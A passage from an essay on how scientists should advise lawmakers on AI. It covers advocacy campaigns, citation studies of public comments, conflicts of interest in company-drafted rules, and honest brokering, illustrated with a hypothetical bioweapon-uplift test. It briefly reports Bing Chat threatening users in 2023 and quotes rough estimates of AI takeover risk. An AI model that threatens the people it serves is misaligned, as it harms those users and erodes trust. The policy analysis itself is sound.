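*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, describes the campaign group ControlAI's meetings with more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, and the rest sat in the House of Lords or the devolved legislatures. Between 80% and 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using tools like ChatGPT for simple tasks. One in three agreed to support a public statement that AI poses an extinction risk and that governments should regulate the most advanced systems.

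García Martínez found that politicians who were told "AI poses an extinction risk" would ask "How so?", which a campaigner lacked the authority to answer convincingly. It worked better to begin with a 2023 statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority, and then show them the signatories, who included Bengio, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of the largest AI companies. If a politician suspected those companies of exaggerating to attract investors, García Martínez pointed out that independent scientists agreed with them, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

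This is open advocacy, and several politicians welcomed it because they had mostly heard from technology firms promoting AI's benefits. The 2023 statement is about priorities, so it contains a value judgement as well as a claim about danger. A politician impressed by the names may accept both without noticing the difference. Politicians who agree to a 45-minute briefing are also probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email, so the success rate may not hold for politicians in general. Their support shows that the briefings persuaded people, but not whether ControlAI's policy was a good one.

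### Counting citations in public comments

Anyone can also advise a US federal agency by commenting on a rule it proposes. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used Pielke's roles to interpret the evidence in such comments. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies. They kept 2,664 after removing duplicates, supplementary documents and anything shorter than two pages.

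A language model extracted the citations, and the researchers checked its accuracy against about 100 comments they had annotated by hand. They sorted the commenters into six types and the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Then they compared how many sources each type of commenter cited in comments of equal length.

| Commenter | Citations, compared with a business | Role that Tran and colleagues suggest |
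|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times as many | Close to a science arbiter |
| Civil society group | 2.3 times | Honest broker |
| Government body | 2.2 times | Close to a science arbiter |
| Trade association | 1.7 times | Issue advocate using legal and official sources |
| Business | Same | Issue advocate |
| Individual | 0.6 times | None |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate that businesses did. About 42% of research citations were to preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed, and no type of commenter relied on these significantly more than the others. More than half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work, but 38 of them produced 55% of all self-citations. They included 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities.

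In these comments, companies did not overwhelm regulators with technical material, a tactic some people fear, though they may have more influence through lobbying and private meetings. It's also awkward for companies that call for evidence-based policy to cite so little evidence.

But the study doesn't show who acted as an honest broker. A campaign group could cite 50 papers in favour of one law, mention no alternative, and still look like a broker by this measure. Tran and colleagues admit that their data don't record which options a comment supports, and call their measures indicators of whether the comment could broaden the evidence. Yet they also write that civil society groups "are acting as *honest brokers*". A better test would be to count the policies each comment describes and check whether the writer admits any drawbacks of the preferred one.

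### Advice from people with a stake

Employees who signed the July letter know things about AI that few outsiders do. Many also have salaries or shares that depend on the rules they propose. This conflict of interest became more visible in November, when Amodei (2026) outlined a law for the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators working inside each company, and would limit how fast AI could be used to improve itself. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) gives further details, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one, and a government power to block training or releases.

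David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping regulation to suit itself. In October he had complained more specifically about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier system. That threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 53. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought the bill would eventually cover much smaller companies.

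Required audits could help a large company because their cost would take up a smaller share of its revenue. If the audits cost $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05% of it on them, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 20%. Rules that apply above a fixed amount of computing would also cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price of a given amount of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $32 million today will cost $1 million in ten years.

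These are good reasons to change the threshold or exempt small companies from some duties, but they don't show that audits are a bad idea. Sacks himself thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. An arbiter could settle part of the argument by listing the companies each threshold would cover now and in five years. Legislators would then have to decide how much risk from small companies to accept.

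Critics who want more regulation also distrust Amodei's plans. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that the September version of the plan would require rivals to adopt practices Anthropic already had. Karpf points out that banks have supervisors in their offices because governments require it and can impose large fines. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill, and who could earn several times as much by joining it, may end up like the accountants who failed to expose fraud at Enron. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation but doesn't want AI companies to design it. The government powers in the November plan partly answer Karpf's objection, since a company could not simply withdraw from a scheme required by law.

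A proposal that benefits its author may still be good, but people need to know about the benefit to judge it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined a 2024 article in which 17 researchers called for evidence-based AI policy. Five of them had company ties that the article did not list. One was Fei-Fei Li, who co-founded the company World Labs and co-led California's working group. A note later added to the article disclosed that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them or the companies.

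### When employees talk to evaluators

Employees may risk their jobs by giving outsiders information that their employer does not want shared. For example, an AI company might fire a safety researcher for breaking its confidentiality rules by telling an outside evaluator about a worrying test result.

The researcher replies that helping evaluators was part of the job and accuses the company of punishing criticism. The company denies this and says it would have treated any other leak the same way.

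Outsiders would find it hard to tell who was right. A company has good reasons to control information that could help attackers or competitors, and staff can break a reasonable rule while trying to do something useful. But even if the company was telling the truth, its remaining employees might hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions, and an outside arbiter depends on those answers. SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, but it might well not cover a disagreement over how someone shared information with an evaluator. Companies could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing, before an evaluation starts, what staff may tell the evaluator and who settles disputes.

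### Staying an arbiter

The argument for arbiters is that people who can measure what AI models do should measure it, answer questions and leave the campaigning to others. A rule on AI has to survive changes of government, so lawmakers in rival parties need to accept the evidence behind it. They are more likely to accept a test result from someone who hasn't asked them to vote for anything, and a tester who campaigns for a bill gives its opponents a reason to doubt the tester's later results.

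The experiments on trust support this only partly, since scientists lost credibility for partisanship more than for openly recommending a policy. But researchers may still be able to keep the trust of both sides on AI. 80,000 Hours cites a Washington Post poll in which 51% of American voters trusted neither party to handle AI. Testing can also interest governments that don't care much about safety. Whittlestone points out in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* that bodies like AISI help ministers follow new technology and prepare for foreign threats.

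Producing good evidence doesn't guarantee that both parties will use it. Tran and colleagues point to a study of congressional committees and think tanks in which only 5% of the cited research papers were cited by both parties.

A more serious difficulty is that the evidence covers some dangers much better than others. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers also find it easier to measure crude bias in a model than its gradual effects on society, and there are no data on disasters that have never happened. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986.

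Arbiters can deal with much of this by publishing a list of what they couldn't test and why. They can also tell a minister what access they would need to answer the question, since that is a factual matter. They can less easily help a minister who has heard only about cyberattacks and never asks about loss of control.

### Pielke's test and the case for options

Pielke's test seems to favour honest brokers. Nearly everyone wants to avoid an AI catastrophe, but people disagree about what to give up to prevent one, such as faster medical research or a lead over China. Experts also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. AI policy is therefore closer to what Pielke calls abortion politics than to tornado politics, and advisers need to do more than answer factual questions.

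However, the test leaves a choice between brokering and open advocacy. The case for a broker also depends on competing advocates failing to give lawmakers a clear view of the options. There is some evidence for this. Campaigners and companies have proposed pauses, audits, disclosure rules and tougher use of existing law, but neither California's working group nor the UN's panel compared them. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), written before the UN panel existed, found no established process for AI researchers to reach agreement on policy questions, and suggested that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, start one. The article that Casper and colleagues criticised had also proposed listing possible policies and working out which would suit different circumstances. That is an honest broker's job, although Casper and colleagues thought the proposal too vague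 for anyone to know when the work was finished.

Opponents of this approach worry that companies will keep building AI while a committee compares its options, making inaction the default policy. Casper and colleagues recall a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Industries have often used such calls for more evidence to postpone regulation, even when the people making them were sincere.

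A broker can respond to the worry about delay by setting a deadline and separating decisions that can wait from those that can't. Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what companies may do with AI from rules about how they do it. The second kind includes requirements to register large models, report incidents and publish risk assessments. Because reporting rules produce the missing evidence, ignorance is a reason to introduce them sooner, even if it may be a reason to delay a ban. Casper and colleagues consider the cost of such rules very small compared with the risks. A start-up might disagree, so a broker should include that cost when comparing the options. Separating the decisions is still a good answer to the worry about delay, since governments could require reports while a committee compares stronger measures.

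### Advocacy when time is short

The 2026 post *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* makes a detailed case for advocacy. Its author runs CeSIA, a think tank that does this kind of work, and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly. The case has five main premises:

1. Some harms from AI may be irreversible, so nobody could correct a mistaken decision to wait.
2. A catastrophe may be only a few years away.
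3. Industry is already lobbying. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.
4. Most of the people who decide have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk.
5. Useful measures already exist, but companies and governments haven't adopted them. The United States, for example, still does not require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

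If all five are right, another hour talking to a minister will usually do more good than another hour of research. Yet by the post's count, US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The author would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates for each researcher.

The evidence for the third premise is strong, at least for Brussels. García Martínez's meetings support the fourth premise, but only for the UK. The author also searched 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI and found "cyber" in 518 and "takeover" in one. A reader pointed out that about 7% of the submissions used other words to raise something like loss of control, so the search made the subject look more neglected than it was.

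The first two premises matter most and are the most disputed. Irreversible harm makes a strong case for caution, but it doesn't show which policy is cautious. Let *B* be the harm of a catastrophe and *A* the cost of a new rule. Suppose the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by *d* in one way but raises it by *e* in another, perhaps because careful companies slow down and careless ones overtake them. The rule is worth having if

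(*d* − *e*) × *B* > *A*.

If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the rule's own downsides, the rule only has to reduce the overall chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points to make up for them. But if the rule raises the overall chance (*e* is larger than *d*), the same stakes count against it. Amodei rejects a pause partly on these grounds, fearing that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Advocates therefore still need research on whether their policy reduces the risk.

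The available estimates are rough. The post quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world continues much as it is, and 7% under a strong international agreement. Greenblatt later raised the second figure to 19%. Any of these figures would justify a great deal of effort if it were right, but they are all one person's judgement, and lawmakers should know that.

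The post's author wants to judge work in AI governance by "minds moved", but a campaign for a harmful law could also score well on that measure. Dean Ball, a critic the author discusses, fears that hasty laws will commit governments to the wrong approach. The author thinks the disagreement is mainly about how likely catastrophe is, since a high enough risk makes inaction more dangerous than a flawed law. But a flawed law could also make catastrophe more likely, and whether it would is a separate question.

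The best reply is that the debate would be no more careful if researchers stayed silent, because companies would still lobby. Advocates can also make their mistakes easier to find. One proposal is that they publish predictions in advance and pay for research that might prove them wrong. Under the same proposal, they would explain their beliefs to policymakers rather than just hand over a recommendation, because a minister who knows the reasons can notice when they no longer apply.

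Advocates may also lose access to the people they hope to influence. The author takes this risk seriously, since officials invite CeSIA to technical meetings partly because they don't see it as a campaign group. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that politicians in Washington are losing patience with AI executives. 80,000 Hours warns that one badly run meeting can make lawmakers less willing to see other groups.

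Some advocates respond by hiding what worries them. The post describes a joint submission by about ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI. They named no specific risk because they feared that officials would stop reading, a guess similar to one SAGE's modellers had made about lockdown in March 2020. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission. Whittlestone allows advocates to promote policies that serve other goals as well as safety, such as better preparation for cyberattacks, provided the policies really do serve those goals. An official who accepts a policy for one reason and later discovers that its supporters had another has good grounds to distrust them.

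### Dividing the work

None of these arguments shows that every researcher should take the same role. Testers need access and trust, brokers need time and a mixture of views, and campaigners need to be free to upset people. The obvious compromise is to give these roles to different people and institutions. AISI or METR could test models, a standing committee could compare policies, and groups like ControlAI could argue for the policies they prefer. The post's author recommends a similar division between "inside voices and outside voices".

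The weakness of this plan is that the field is small. The post counts about 45 non-technical AI safety organisations with about 500 people. Many of them know one another, and some will move back and forth between a testing body and a campaign or company. A lawmaker who dislikes a campaign may also distrust the testers, even if their organisations are legally separate. Dividing the roles also doesn't guarantee that anyone will do the broker's work. The post's ratio counts only researchers and advocates, and its author wants to move people from one group to the other.

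Disclosure helps if it is specific. The signatories of the July letter named their employers and commented in a personal capacity, but a legislator might also want to know whether they held shares. Someone who moves from reporting results to giving advice during a meeting could say, "Those were our test results. What follows is my own view, and I own shares in a company that this law would affect." Listeners could then accept the results even if they rejected the advice.

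Disclosing past advocacy won't always be enough. If someone has campaigned for a law, disclosing the campaign won't make their test of whether the law is needed look impartial, so another tester should check the work or take it over. A waiting period would also be sensible for staff who leave an official testing body to lobby for a company it has tested, but in a field this small, a long wait could drive away people the testing bodies need.

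### A dangerous test result

In the previous section's invented test, ten of 100 untrained volunteers completed a harmless laboratory task with a search engine, and 30 of 100 did so with an AI model. Suppose the company then adds a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions, and 14 of another 100 volunteers succeed with the filtered model. The company plans to release the model in three weeks, and the minister asks what to do.

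A pure scientist would normally publish the results and do nothing more. In this case the scientist must also decide what to publish, because a detailed paper could show an attacker which questions to ask. The scientist might publish the success rates and keep the methods private, but would still not discuss the results with the minister.

An arbiter would turn the minister's question into one they could answer from the test results: "Without the filter, the model made success three times as likely. With it, we found an increase of four percentage points, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 13 points. We didn't test trained biologists, or people who had weeks to get round the filter. I can't tell you whether that risk is acceptable."

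An honest broker would look beyond the model to DNA suppliers, which an attacker might need, even though the minister had not asked about them. Suppose that someone makes a serious attempt every two years, that the laboratory task represents the whole difficulty of an attack, and that screening DNA orders would halve every attacker's chance of success.

| Option | Successful attacks per century | Main cost |
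|---|---|---|
| Release without the filter | 15 | More attacks |
| Release with the filter | 7 | The filter also blocks some useful questions |
| No release | 5 | Researchers lose a tool that might speed up medicine |
| Release with the filter, and screen DNA orders | 3.5 | Laboratories pay more and wait longer for DNA |
| No release, and screen DNA orders | 2.5 | Both of the previous costs |

The fourth row might surprise the minister, because with both safeguards the country could have the model and still face fewer attacks than it does now. The broker would add that all these numbers depend on a guess about how often people attempt attacks. That guess doesn't affect the order of the rows, but the order does depend on how well the filter and the screening work. The broker would also explain that the government can't currently order the company to hold the model back, so stopping the release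 would require the company's agreement or a new law.

An issue advocate might say, "Ask the company not to release anything until you have passed a law on DNA screening. I would rather delay some medical research than accept even a small chance of someone deliberately starting a pandemic. I should tell you that I have campaigned for this law for two years." Another advocate could argue just as openly for releasing the model with its filter now, because delay also harms sick people.

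The stealth advocate says, "The science shows that this model isn't safe to release." The test showed how many volunteers succeeded, but how much danger counts as unsafe is a value judgement. Someone who favours release can be a stealth advocate too, by saying that there is no scientific basis for delay because nobody has yet used the model in an attack.

### Where the pandemic is a poor guide

Covid advisers had far better data than AI advisers have on the largest risks. They could count admissions and deaths every day, so an error in the doubling time became obvious within weeks. Humanity has never lost control of AI, so there are no past cases to count. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers quoted by Casper and colleagues, conclude that estimating the probability of such a disaster "is not meaningful". That may go too far, since a government has to act on some view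 of the risk, even if it never writes down a number. But the lack of past cases does mean that advisers can be badly wrong for years without finding out. Cyberattacks and other frequent harms are more like Covid, because governments can count them.

Private companies also own much of the evidence. Anthropic could remove material from METR's report, whereas British hospitals reported their admissions to the government, and no company could remove the worst figures before SAGE saw them. Companies may also have a reason not to write evidence down, because an engineer's email about a possible fault could later help someone sue the company, according to legal guidance quoted by Casper and colleagues. Governments mainly needed advisers who could interpret the data during the pandemic, but for AI they first need a legal right to see it.

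AI researchers also disagree about more than Covid advisers did. SAGE's members argued about how fast the virus was spreading and which measures would work, but not about whether it could kill large numbers of people. AI researchers still disagree about whether loss of control is a serious danger. Hallett's preference for a single agreed view would therefore suit an AI committee less well than it suited SAGE. The IPCC is a better model. Bommasani describes how its authors use standard terms for likelihood, set out alternative interpretations and attach dissenting comments when they can't agree.

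Decisions about AI may also be harder to reverse. Ministers could close schools in March and reopen them after infections fell. They can also delay a model's release, but once a company lets people download the model itself, no government can reliably recover every copy. A British government could impose a lockdown on its own, but it can't set the pace of AI research in California or China. An adviser in London who recommends slowing down has to explain which other governments would need to agree, and what Britain should do if they refuse.
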